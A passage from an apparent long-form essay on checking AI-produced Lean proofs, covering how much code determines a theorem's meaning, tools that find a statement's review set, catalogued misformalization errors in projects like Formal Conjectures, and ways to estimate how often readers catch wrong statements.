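These rules did not keep submissions down. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, up to twice the usual 800, but STOC's public list has 1,665. If each comes with a video of the requested length, the 99 committee members could divide the videos among themselves and watch them all in about six to eight hours per member, far less time than reading the proofs would take. But a video is weaker evidence of understanding than a conversation, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI helped to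 prepare, and viewers cannot ask questions. The committee calls the rules experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

### What each goal asks of people

Somebody who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can reply that none of this reading is necessary. The blogger sunshowers (2026) makes this case for the Riemann hypothesis in *When science communicators spread misinformation*. The astrophysicist Angela Collier had joked that nobody could check a proof of 250,000 pages. In response, sunshowers says that many people have checked it, and that the kernels' guarantee does not depend on anybody understanding the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the 250,000-page figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

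Alpöge released no paper with the Lean code, so there was no written argument that the code could fail to match. Torres notes that this leaves people with only the formal statement to check. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people using AI models had reported problems in the proof. Whether or not those problems prove serious, Masullo's proof was less certain after months of expert reading than Alpöge's was after a day of machine checks.

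Some critics would not call Alpöge's code a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from. The code does satisfy David Hilbert's century-old definition, a sequence of formal statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. But Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article written that way. People can decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true without agreeing on what to call a proof. sunshowers passes on a suggestion that would settle most of the disagreement, which is to call the machine-checkable object a *certificate* and keep "proof" for an argument that people can follow.

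People who want different things from a result therefore have different amounts of work to do:

| Goal | What people have to do |
|---|---|
| Know that the theorem is true | Check the formal statement and make sure that the machine checks have run on it |
| Have a correct paper | Read the written argument, or compare it with the Lean proof step by step |
| Understand why the theorem is true | Study the argument until somebody can explain, simplify or reuse it |

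A paper's correctness matters even to people who already accept its theorem, because mathematicians borrow intermediate results. OpenAI's Lemma 8.6 gives a four-derivative bound, but Lean's kernel has checked only the five-derivative version. Anyone who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another proof must read the paper's argument or prove the bound in Lean themselves. Bastounis and colleagues add that an incorrect paper could mislead future AI systems, which learn from the mathematical literature.

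Understanding a proof takes the most work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's remark about the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof but left other mathematicians to explain its ideas. In his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao called for less credit for being first to a proof and more credit for work like this, including refereeing, exposition and the search for a theorem's "right proof", which is often not its first one.

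How well people need to understand a result depends on what they plan to do with it. Tao has asked audiences to imagine a cancer treatment designed by an AI. It has a formal certificate and a successful phase 3 trial, but nobody understands how the AI found it. Hullman (2026) reports in *Verification Is Not Knowledge* that Tao's critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would obviously take it. The patient only needs the treatment to work, but a researcher hoping to adapt it to another cancer would also need to know why it works.

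## How much code can change what a theorem says

People who only want to know whether a theorem is true still have to check its formal statement, and the four views first differ on how much work that is. Miranda is thinking of theorems like Fermat's, which can be stated in one line. Buzzard knows of statements that depend on thousands of lines of code, and Kallel and El Louadi think that even a short file can take an expert days. They all argue from examples, but a program can identify the code that affects any given theorem's meaning.

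### What to read and what to skip

A large Lean project contains thousands of *declarations* (named definitions, theorems and axioms). Lean Atlas, a reviewing tool by Yanahama and Sannai, picks out the ones that matter to what a theorem says, using Lean's existing distinction between types and values. Every declaration has a type, and every definition or theorem also has a value. A theorem's type is its claim, and its value is its proof. A definition's type gives only the kind of object it introduces, while its value is the construction of that object.

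The definition `def twice (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n + n` has the type of a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. Squaring has the same type, so only the value `n + n` distinguishes `twice` from squaring. Anyone reading a theorem about `twice` therefore has to look at the value in the definition. However, replacing one valid proof of a theorem with another does not change what the theorem claims.

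The tool therefore follows every link from one declaration to another, except links that occur only inside a theorem's proof. This small project of six declarations proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def twice (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n + n

def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = twice k

def half (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n / 2

theorem twice_add (a b : ℕ) :
    twice (a + b) = twice a + twice b := by
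  simp only [twice]; omega

theorem twice_half (n : ℕ) (h : IsEven n) :
    twice (half n) = n := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h
  simp only [half, twice]; omega

theorem isEven_add (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  ⟨half m + half n, by
    rw [twice_add, twice_half m hm, twice_half n hn]⟩
```

The search, which Yanahama and Sannai call Lean Compass, starts from the main theorem, `isEven_add`, and keeps a list of declarations still to examine:

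| Step | Declaration examined | Added to the list | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `isEven_add` | `IsEven`, which is in its claim | `half`, `twice`, `twice_add` and `twice_half`, which are only in its proof |
| 2 | `IsEven` | `twice`, which is in its value | Nothing |
| 3 | `twice` | Nothing, because addition comes from Lean's core library | Nothing |

The list is now empty. The three declarations examined are the theorem's *review set*, the project's own declarations whose meaning can affect what the theorem says. A search that also followed links inside proofs would have reached all six. The search skips `twice` at step 1 but reaches it at step 2, because the definition of `IsEven` uses it.

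Suppose someone mistyped `n + n` as `n + n + n` in `twice`. `IsEven` would then mean "divisible by 3". The main theorem would look the same and still be true, since the sum of two multiples of 3 is a multiple of 3. An AI could repair the proof by changing `half` to divide by 3, and Lean would accept it. Only someone who read the definition of `twice` would notice the error. A mistake in `half` could break the proof but could not change the claim.

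Lean Compass also adds every axiom the project declares to the review set, because the kernel accepts axioms without proof. If a project has several main theorems, its review set combines the sets for each theorem.

### Why skipping proofs is safe

Yanahama and Sannai argue that if everything in the review set and the trusted base (Lean's core library and Mathlib) has its intended meaning, then so does the theorem. Code can affect a claim only if it appears in the claim itself or in a definition that the claim uses, directly or through other definitions. The search follows every dependency except those that start inside a theorem's proof, which the kernel has checked.

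Less obviously, a definition can depend on a theorem. In *A Formal Abstract of the Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, van Doorn (2019) defines the Leech lattice, a highly symmetrical grid of points in 24 dimensions, by asserting that there is an "even unimodular" lattice in which every nonzero vector has squared length at least 4, then using Lean's choice axiom to pick one. Without the length condition, there would be 24 different lattices to choose from, and the definition might refer to the wrong one. A reader therefore has to check the assertion, and Lean Compass keeps it in the review set. The reader can still skip its proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the choice cannot depend on which proof an author supplied.

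A review set can also contain more than a reader needs. If the code that builds the zeta function were part of a project instead of Mathlib, Lean Compass would keep every definition in that code, although a reader could rely on the two short theorems that identify the function.

### Six projects

Yanahama and Sannai tried the search on selected theorems from six projects. They compared the number of declarations a full search reaches with the number it reaches when it ignores proofs. The second number includes the theorem itself, so 1 means the statement uses nothing outside the trusted base.

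| Project | Average reduction | Declarations left per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | Over 99% | 1 to 2 |
| Carleson's theorem | 96.2% | 5 to 105 |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% | 2 to 14 |
| Theoretical physics library | 69.0% | 11 to 94 |
| Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem | 59.8% | 1 to 16 |
| Cryptographic signatures | 27.3% | 8 to 22 |

For the classical Carleson theorem, the search reduces 1,963 declarations to 5. The theorems in Yanahama and Sannai's own cryptography project are about particular algorithms for a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Lean represents those algorithms as definitions built on other definitions, so the search has to keep most of those definitions.

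The percentages are a poor guide to how much reading is left, because longer proofs contain more that the search can discard. The cryptography project has by far the lowest reduction, yet its five theorems leave an average of only 18 declarations each. The nine Carleson theorems leave an average of 44. The largest Carleson review sets belong to intermediate results, which a reader interested only in the classical theorem can ignore.

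Even the remaining count does not measure reading time. `IsEven` takes a few seconds to understand, while one definition from the theory of operator algebras could take a specialist an afternoon. Yanahama and Sannai acknowledge that they did not measure reading time, and they propose experiments with mathematicians to do so.

### Short files with many new definitions

Kallel and El Louadi measured the files behind OpenAI's ten August results. The proof files total about 20.6 MB and the twelve statement files about 55.6 KB, so the proofs are 379 times larger. The statement file on non-sofic groups is 1,117 bytes, roughly half a page, and the longest, on the closest vector problem, is 10,839 bytes. Kallel and El Louadi think the right reader could get through the 223 lines on Connes's conjecture in an afternoon.

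That seems to support Miranda. But Kallel and El Louadi also counted 218 local definitions in those files, which support 38 theorem statements. The file on spherical codes has 60, the one on the closest vector problem has 40 and the one on Connes's conjecture has 22, while the files on Ramsey numbers and non-sofic groups have 3 each. A specialist has to compare each definition with the standard notion, and Kallel and El Louadi expect this to take days for a result like the one on Connes's conjecture. They do not report having timed anyone, so both the afternoon and the days are guesses.

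There is good reason to worry about definitions. Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2022 analysis of 150 failed translations in which mismatched definitions were the most common problem. The closest vector file contains its own definition of NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a short certificate that the answer is yes, and a definition like this can be wrong. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, an online collection of formal statements, had a mistake in its definition of NP until September 2026. The way it encoded certificates put every yes-or-no problem in NP, including problems that no computer can solve. The claim that P and NP differ would then have been easy to prove, since P contains only problems that computers can solve quickly.

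Kallel and El Louadi don't count how many of the 218 definitions had a counterpart in Mathlib, so their figure doesn't separate avoidable definitions from those that fill gaps in the library. It also gives a one-line abbreviation the same weight as a model of a Turing machine. They acknowledge that the count ignores difficulty and that file size is a crude measure of reading effort.

### Statements that need thousands of lines

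Buzzard's examples on Xena are much longer. The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. It predicts which of a shape's topological features, roughly its holes, come from smaller shapes also defined by polynomials. The "cycle class map" takes each smaller shape to the feature it produces. Mathlib does not yet have this map or some of the other ingredients needed, so a formal statement proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures depends on over 10,000 lines of additional code.

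*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* contained a shorter statement, but Buzzard showed in September that the statement was vacuously true. Its definition of a shape put two requirements on the shape's points that only a shape with no points could meet, and the conjecture holds trivially for such shapes. The file also listed some properties of the cycle class map without constructing it, and a map that sends everything to zero has all of those properties. With that map, repairing the first mistake would have made the conjecture false. The collection now marks the statement as incomplete, and its maintainers describe a faithful replacement as a substantial project.

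The other example, the classification of finite simple groups, is a theorem with a proof. It lists every finite group that is *simple*, meaning that it cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number cannot be factored. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long. In October the AI company Axiom released a Lean version that its agents had written in 24 days, according to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). This version has 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues counted 2.05 million declarations in it (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

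The theorem itself looks short. With the names changed, the version that van Doorn wrote in 2019 is:

```
theorem classification (G : Group)
    (hfin : IsFinite G) (hsimple : IsSimple G) :
    IsCyclicOfPrimeOrder G ∨ IsAlternating G ∨
    IsLieType G ∨ IsSporadic G
```

The symbol ∨ means "or". The terms in the last line take the most work to define. Groups of Lie type form sixteen infinite families, and van Doorn's definition of them uses algebraic geometry and combines fourteen pieces of data. The 26 sporadic groups belong to no family, so each needs its own description. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

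Axiom's statement is in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and review, following plans that people control. Buzzard reports that the file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from the library, and that about 5,600 of these are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions. There is about one crucial line for every 7,700 lines in Axiom's project, a far lower ratio than the Carleson project's one in 200, but there is still about 33 times as much to read as in the 170-line Carleson file. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

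### When a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's formal statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. His reason is that a mistake in the theorem's list of groups could make the theorem impossible to prove. For example, the claim that every prime number below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7 would be false, and so unprovable, if somebody left 5 off the list. Similarly, if a typo made the definition of one sporadic group describe something else, the real group would still be finite and simple but would be missing from the list. Unless another entry happened to cover it, the theorem would be false, so a valid proof is good evidence that no group is missing.

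However, a theorem can still be proved when its list is too long. For example, every prime below 10 is one of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, even though 9 is not prime. If `IsLieType` accidentally applied to every group, the classification would be trivial, and a definition of "simple" that excluded some simple groups would make the classification easier to prove. An error as large as the first is unlikely here, because the agents worked through the published argument and had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from it, and a trivial theorem should not have needed that much work. A subtler error, such as listing a 27th sporadic group that isn't simple, would go unnoticed, although the theorem would still be true.

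People can also test a definition by proving facts about it. Buzzard wrote in 2024 that the sporadic groups should be easy to define but that proving anything about the definitions would be much harder. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26, though not the Monster, and proves that each is simple and has the right number of elements. No other simple group has the same number of elements as a sporadic group, so those two facts identify each one. If somebody proved both facts for Tau Ceti's definitions, or proved that Tau Ceti's groups match Höhn's, a reader could skip the definitions of those groups.

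How much weight a proof carries also depends on whether mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true. Suppose a reader thinks that a formal statement has a 90% chance of being faithful, and that half of all unfaithful statements are easy to prove by accident. For a known theorem, assume that the AI is certain to prove a faithful version. After seeing a proof, the reader should think the statement is faithful with probability

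0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 95%.

For an open problem, suppose instead that the AI has only a 1 in 20 chance of proving a faithful version. The probability is then

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 47%.

So the same event makes the reader more confident about the known theorem and much less confident about the open problem. The inputs are invented, and the second figure rises as AI systems get better at solving open problems. The classification of finite simple groups is the favourable case, because mathematicians had accepted it long before Axiom's proof. A quick proof of the old Hodge statement would have been a reason to suspect an error in the statement.

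Karazoupis (2026) deliberately constructed an extreme case in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. In effect, Karazoupis replaced p + q = n with p + q − n = 0. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 when the true result would be negative, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even n from 6 upwards. Comparator accepted the proof with six kernel checks. The proof is no evidence that the statement expresses Goldbach's conjecture, because the mistake made the statement provable. The maintainers of *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* now ask anyone who changes a statement to add a test showing that the new version is not trivially provable or refutable.

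### What trusting Mathlib saves

All the review sets above leave out Mathlib. The Riemann hypothesis shows roughly how much reading this saves. In the files Sutherland published for Alpöge's proof, the five exported statements contain 51,692 declarations and the full proof contains 1,468,418. The statements import only Mathlib, and a kernel needs all 51,692 declarations to build them from Lean's primitives. These declarations include definitions of the complex numbers, integrals and the zeta function, along with all the lemmas those definitions require and their proofs.

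A reader who trusts nothing could still skip the declarations that occur only inside proofs. Sutherland's figures don't show how many would remain, and Yanahama and Sannai exclude Mathlib from their graphs. But even if the reader could skip nine-tenths of the declarations, more than 5,000 would be left to audit. A reader who trusts Mathlib doesn't have to audit any of them.

Trust in Mathlib's definitions has a better basis than the word of one project's authors. Experts review the definitions, and proving the library's theorems also tests them, since a wrong definition tends to obstruct someone's proof. Experts can still miss things, as they did with s = 1 in the first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who trusts a definition still has to know what it means.

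The length of a theorem's statement depends far more on what Mathlib already contains than on how hard the proof is. Grigori Perelman's famous work proved the Poincaré conjecture, which is that every closed three-dimensional space in which all loops shrink to a point is a sphere. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that the Lean proof has about 3.2 million lines, but that the theorem's statement uses only Mathlib.

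| Theorem or conjecture | Lean code in the project | Code to read outside Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | About 17 million lines | A one-line theorem naming Mathlib's statement |
| Poincaré conjecture | About 3.2 million lines | The theorem's statement alone |
| Carleson's theorem and its generalization | About 35,600 lines | 170 lines |
| Counterexample to Connes's conjecture | About 37,000 lines | 223 lines |
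| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof | Over 10,000 lines |

The last column would change if people trusted more libraries. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of some 16 million lines, based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, and invites researchers and AI agents to import its definitions. If readers trusted this library, the code left to check for many statements in algebraic geometry could shrink to a few lines, even if nobody had checked the library's definitions. Tau Ceti's developers call AI-formalized definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and hope to make theirs reliable by proving more theorems with them. They are also working on ways to audit long definition chains quickly. Anyone who reports a small review set should therefore say which libraries it assumes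 are correct.

### A measurement that would settle the question

We can't tell from these figures what is typical, because Yanahama and Sannai selected six projects, Kallel and El Louadi measured one release, and Buzzard chose the Hodge conjecture and the simple groups to illustrate how long a statement can get. OpenAI's October release offers a better sample, because it contains 290 theorems with Lean code. Somebody could set aside those whose code states a different theorem, draw 50 of the rest at random, and compute the review set for each, trusting only Lean's core library and Mathlib.

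Two specialists could then compare each statement with its paper, recording how long they spent on each definition and which definitions Mathlib already had. Kallel and El Louadi did not count the definitions already in Mathlib. The hours per statement are the audit cost in their model of supply and demand, and they assumed this cost would not fall.

If most statements took an hour or two, Miranda would be right about most research mathematics, and cases like the Hodge conjecture would be exceptions that people could plan for. If most took days, Kallel and El Louadi would be right that separating statements from proofs leaves the time-consuming part in place. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether Mathlib's growth is reducing the time needed or new research needs new definitions as fast as Mathlib adds them.

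## How reliably people notice a wrong statement

A specialist can spend two hours on a formal statement and still miss an error. In the first Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis, its authors missed the problem at s = 1, but two outsiders spotted it. Which outcome is more typical depends on the kinds of errors statements contain and the share that readers catch.

### Six ways a statement can go wrong

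Kallel and El Louadi list six types of mismatch for auditors to look for. They illustrate two of them with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. For the other four they point to features of OpenAI's August files that somebody ought to check, without claiming that any is a mistake. For those four, this table uses confirmed errors from other projects instead:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
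|---|---|---|
| Quantifier scope | "For every" and "there is" come in the wrong order | Kepler conjecture: a constant for each packing, or one constant for all packings |
| Reformulated target | The authors formalize a convenient substitute for the claim | Kepler conjecture: density in a finite container, not in all of space |
| Home-made definition | The project writes its own version of a standard notion | A definition of "all coefficients are odd" that no polynomial satisfies |
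| Restricted domain | The statement covers fewer objects than the claim | A class of test functions that contains only the zero function |
| Hypothesis met by construction | An object satisfies the formal condition but isn't the intended object | The old Hodge statement, where a map sending everything to zero could pass as the cycle class map |
| Substituted encoding | A claim about computation depends on a home-made model of computers | The definition of NP that let in every yes-or-no problem |

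### The constant in the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74.05%. The formal proof approaches this through containers. For a packing V of balls of radius 1, let δ(V, r) be the fraction of a spherical container of radius r that the balls fill. Two possible statements differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

A constant for each packing: for every V there is a c such that, for every r, δ(V, r) ≤ π/√18 + c/r

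One constant for all packings: there is a c such that, for every V and every r, δ(V, r) ≤ π/√18 + c/r

The formal proof establishes a version of the statement in which the constant can depend on the packing, but Kallel and El Louadi write that the intended statement requires one constant for all packings. They call this the clearest documented case of a misplaced quantifier.

The original texts do not support that reading. In the source they cite, *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"* (2017), Scharf writes that the bound with a constant for each packing already implies the Kepler conjecture. For any one packing, c is fixed, so c/r shrinks towards 0 as the container grows, and only π/√18 remains in the limit, which is what the conjecture is about.

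Scharf wanted one constant for all packings for a different purpose, to bound how many balls fit in a container of a given size. The weaker version is useless for this. In a container of radius 10, for instance, c = 2.6 raises the bound to just over 1, which excludes nothing because no packing can fill more than the whole container. A single known constant would limit every packing at once, and Scharf calculated one by following Hales's proofs.

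Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) had disclosed the choice in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* almost three years earlier. They knew that one constant works for all packings, but wrote that they "only formalize the weaker statement that allows c to depend on V". They also explained that they used a finite container to keep the formal statement as simple as possible. Kallel and El Louadi use this as their example of a reformulated target. A reader can recover the traditional statement by letting r grow.

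So neither Kepler example is an error that readers missed. The six types are still a sensible checklist, but Kallel and El Louadi give no confirmed example of any of them, and they acknowledge that they have not tried the list on a large collection of statements.

### Errors in a reviewed collection

A much larger record of real mistakes comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures in Lean. The collection has 7,559 statements, many of them based on problems posed by Paul Erdős. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Before the public release in May 2025, outside experts including Buzzard and Rute also audited the general setup and the initial problems. Contributors have nevertheless corrected 291 misformalizations:

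| Source of the error | Corrections |
|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the claim, for example with a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis | 140 |
| Misunderstanding Lean's types or operators, for example forgetting that the natural numbers include 0 | 103 |
| A convention that the informal text left unstated | 23 |
| An informal text that had changed as people repeated it, usually through typos | 15 |
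| Lean syntax, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| A mathematical mistake in the informal text | 1 |

In 39 of the 291 cases, the informal text was incomplete or wrong. Kallel and El Louadi's six types don't cover these cases, because they all take the informal claim as the standard. The most common errors, such as leaving out a hypothesis or forgetting about zero, are also more mundane than most of their types.

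The formal statement of a single problem can contain several errors. Erdős Problem 274 is about *exact coverings* of a group, which divide all its elements among finitely many cosets (shifted copies of subgroups). The question is whether any group has an exact covering by two or more cosets, all of different sizes. The first Lean version had a quantifier error. It fixed a group at the start and posed the question for that group alone, so the answer could differ from group to group.

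The same Lean version also used an existing general definition of a partition, which only required the subgroups to generate the whole group. This is too weak. In the group of numbers 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different sizes and together generate the group, since 3 + 4 = 1 modulo 6. They satisfy the definition but are not an exact covering, because both contain 0 and neither contains 1 or 5. A contributor corrected the statement by writing a new definition, so using an existing definition is not always safer than writing one.

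In other cases the wrong version looks almost identical to the right one. Problem 1054 asks whether, for a certain function f, the ratio f(n)/n has an infinite upper limit, meaning that it exceeds every bound. With some details removed, the two versions are:

```
limsup (fun n => f n / n = ⊤)    -- wrong
limsup (fun n => f n / n) = ⊤    -- right
```

The symbol `⊤` stands for infinity. In the wrong version the bracket closes too late, so the question becomes whether f(n)/n is itself infinite for infinitely many n. For positive n it never is, because f(n) is an ordinary whole number, so anyone could have "solved" the problem by answering no. The definition of polynomials with odd coefficients had an equally small flaw, since it required every coefficient to be odd, including those above the polynomial's degree, which are all 0.

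The 291 corrections come to about 4% of the current collection, but this is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors remain. A later audit gives a better estimate. Partly with AI help, the maintainers rechecked a sample of 100 statements that they had frozen as a test for AI systems, and found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Half of the 100 were research results, and the rest were textbook problems, tests and other supporting statements.

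Seven of the 14 statements differed slightly in meaning from the intended claim but were at least as hard to prove. Four could not be proved. The remaining three were weaker than intended, and these are the dangerous ones, because a valid proof would have established less than its readers believed.

People had reviewed all of these statements, but we can't tell from the audit what share of the errors they caught, because there is no record of how many errors the drafts contained. If 20 of the 100 drafts were wrong, reviewers caught 6 of them, or 30%. If 70 were wrong, they caught 56, or 80%.

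### What other readers found

The mathematician Boris Alexeev came across many misformalizations while working on Erdős problems with Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic. Alexeev, in *Formalization of Erdős problems* (2025), gives no totals but describes three cases:

- **Problem 480.** The Lean statement required m ≠ 0 when it should have required n ≠ 0. Aristotle exposed this by finding a counterexample.
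- **Problem 56.** Two mathematicians had disproved this conjecture in 1994 with a counterexample whose parameter was 212. Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters as small as 2, because the conjecture left a hypothesis unstated. Alexeev added the hypothesis and formalized the 1994 argument, making an off-by-one error of his own on the way.
- **Problem 124.** Erdős and three colleagues posed a question in 1996. Erdős restated it shortly before his death with different hypotheses, and may not have noticed that the new version had a simple solution. Aristotle solved the new version. The Lean statement also contained a hypothesis that nobody had intended, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not use it.

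Alexeev concluded that misformalization was a big issue and more frequent than he had expected. He suspects that mathematicians make more slips in Lean than in a language like Python, partly because they know it less well and partly because nobody runs a statement the way they run a program. Most of his cases were found because an AI tried to prove or disprove the statement. That method finds statements that are false or suspiciously easy, so his experience is little evidence of how many subtler errors he and other readers missed.

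In kinetic theory, by contrast, a person found the error by inspection. In *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, Miller (2026) describes a month of directing Claude Code, which wrote the Lean code. The Vlasov equation describes how a large cloud of interacting particles evolves. A *weak solution* satisfies the equation in an averaged sense. For every *test function*, a smooth function that is zero outside some bounded region, the function's average over the particles must change at the rate the equation prescribes.

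The project's definition of smoothness was wrong by one annotation:

```
ContDiff ℝ ⊤ φ           -- wrong
ContDiff ℝ (⊤ : ℕ∞) φ    -- right
```

In the version of Mathlib that Miller used, the wrong line required φ to be *real-analytic*, meaning that near each point it equals the sum of its Taylor series. A real-analytic function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere, so the only remaining test function was the zero function. Its average is 0 whatever the particles do, so any evolution counted as a weak solution, even one in which particles with nonzero velocity never moved.

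The faulty definition made it trivial to prove that particles obeying Newton's laws give a weak solution, and Lean accepted the proof. An error like this is easier to discover when the definition appears in a theorem's hypothesis. Miller's project also includes a proof that, under certain conditions, the particles in every weak solution follow the paths determined by the forces. That theorem would have been false under the faulty definition, which counted particles that never move as a weak solution, so no proof could have succeeded.

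Miller caught the mistake before publication with `#check`, a command that displays an expression's type. The check took thirty seconds, and the correction affected twelve places in the code. The symbol `⊤` had once meant "smooth" here, but Mathlib had changed its meaning, and the old notation still compiled. A library update can therefore make a statement wrong after somebody has read and approved it. *Formal Conjectures* cites this risk as a reason for tying each benchmark release to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib.

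*M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most reassuring audit, of an AI system that translated 479 pages of textbooks and research papers into Lean. An expert compared each of the 875 theorems the system was to prove with its source passage, using a checklist that covered quantifiers, side conditions, the strength of the conclusion, and any assumptions that Lean's version had added or dropped. The audit led to no changes, but the team kept no record of the individual judgements. The audit covered theorems and lemmas, whereas the project's 4,116 declarations also include definitions.

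Wang and colleagues also found an error in FATE-H, someone else's benchmark of 100 algebra problems in Lean. Other teams had already tested their provers on it. M2F couldn't solve four of the problems. After the failed attempts drew attention to one of them, experts confirmed that its statement was inconsistent.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe another careful review in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, checked 18 AI-written statements for a new benchmark. The paper does not report how many he had to correct.

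| Audit | Who read | Statements | Errors | When errors surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal Conjectures*, whole collection | Reviewers with Lean and subject knowledge, then the wider community | 7,559 | 291 corrected | After publication, in the public corrections it cites |
| *Formal Conjectures*, frozen sample | Maintainers, with AI help | 100 | At least 14 | After publication |
| Erdős problems | Alexeev, using Aristotle | No total | "Many"; three described | After publication, at least for Problem 124 |
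| Vlasov equation | Miller | 299 declarations in the project; number read not given | One definition, corrected in 12 places | Before publication |
| M2F | An expert | 875 | None | No errors |
| FATE-H | Experts, after failed proof attempts | 100 | At least 1 | After publication |
| New Erdős benchmark | Bloom | 18 | Not reported | Not reported |

### What a clean audit can mean

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the statements are good or that the reader is not noticing the errors. Let e be the share of statements that are wrong and d the chance that the reader notices a wrong one. If the reader's successes and failures are independent, the chance that an audit of N statements finds nothing is

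(1 − e·d)ᴺ

For the 875 statements in M2F, this falls below 5% once e·d exceeds about 0.34%. The result therefore limits the product of the two rates, and what it implies about the statements depends on the reader:

| Share of errors the reader notices | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong statements among 875 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 3 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 6 |
| 10% | 3.4% | 30 |
| 2% | 17% | 150 |

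M2F's statements are probably more reliable than the frozen sample in *Formal Conjectures*. For them to be equally unreliable, the expert would have had to miss about 98% of the errors, which is hard to believe. Textbooks also spell out their assumptions more fully than lists of open problems do. M2F later proved all 875 statements, so none of them is false, whereas four of the errors in the frozen sample made a statement unprovable.

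Differences in the standards the readers applied may explain part of the gap. Half of the errors in the frozen sample were slight shifts in meaning, which a more lenient expert might have accepted as equivalent. The calculation also assumes that the reader has an independent chance of noticing each error. If the expert misunderstood one definition that fifty theorems use, all fifty could be wrong and the audit would still find no errors.

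### Testing the readers

None of these audits measured d. They don't report how often two people agreed about the same statement, or how many known errors a reader caught. The direct way to measure d is to plant errors in statements and count how many of them readers catch.

*Formal Conjectures* has already produced much of the material for a test of how often readers notice errors, because each of its 291 corrections leaves a wrong version and a corrected one. Researchers could choose 100 such pairs and recruit mathematicians who have not seen them. Each reader would get the informal problem with one of the two Lean versions, picked at random, and decide whether the Lean version was faithful. Readers who rejected a statement would also have to identify the error, so that a lucky guess would not count. The test would measure the share of errors that people catch, the share of faithful statements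 that they wrongly reject, and the time they take.

If two people read each statement, the same experiment would measure how often they agree. It would still need planted errors, because two people who approve everything agree perfectly. Varying how common the errors are would also be useful, because someone who has just approved forty correct statements in a row may read the next one less carefully than someone who expects half of them to be wrong.

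An ordinary audit could include a smaller version of this test. Suppose someone had slipped 30 wrong statements into the M2F audit. Since the expert found no errors in the original statements, catching 27 of the 30 would put the error rate among the originals below about 0.4%, while catching only 3 would mean it could be as high as 3.4%.

When an audit finds errors, a second independent reader can help estimate how many remain. Suppose one reader finds 10 errors and another finds 8, of which 4 are the same. The second reader caught 4 of the first reader's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 40%, so the 8 errors that reader found are about 40% of a total of 20. Together they have found 14, which leaves about 6. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, and the method gives no estimate if neither reader finds any errors.

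A test that plants known errors would probably make readers look somewhat better at noticing wrong statements than they are. The 291 corrections are mistakes that somebody eventually noticed, often because an AI had proved or disproved the statement. Errors that nobody has noticed are probably harder to spot.

Some questions also have more than one faithful translation into Lean. Part of Erdős Problem 741 concerns the *density* of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. If that share never settles toward a single value as one counts higher, mathematicians can use its upper or lower limiting value instead. A Google DeepMind system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that the version for lower density remains open. Two readers could disagree about which Lean statement is faithful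 to the problem without either having missed anything. The experiment should leave such problems out or give credit to readers who point out the ambiguity.

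## How many people can read a Lean statement

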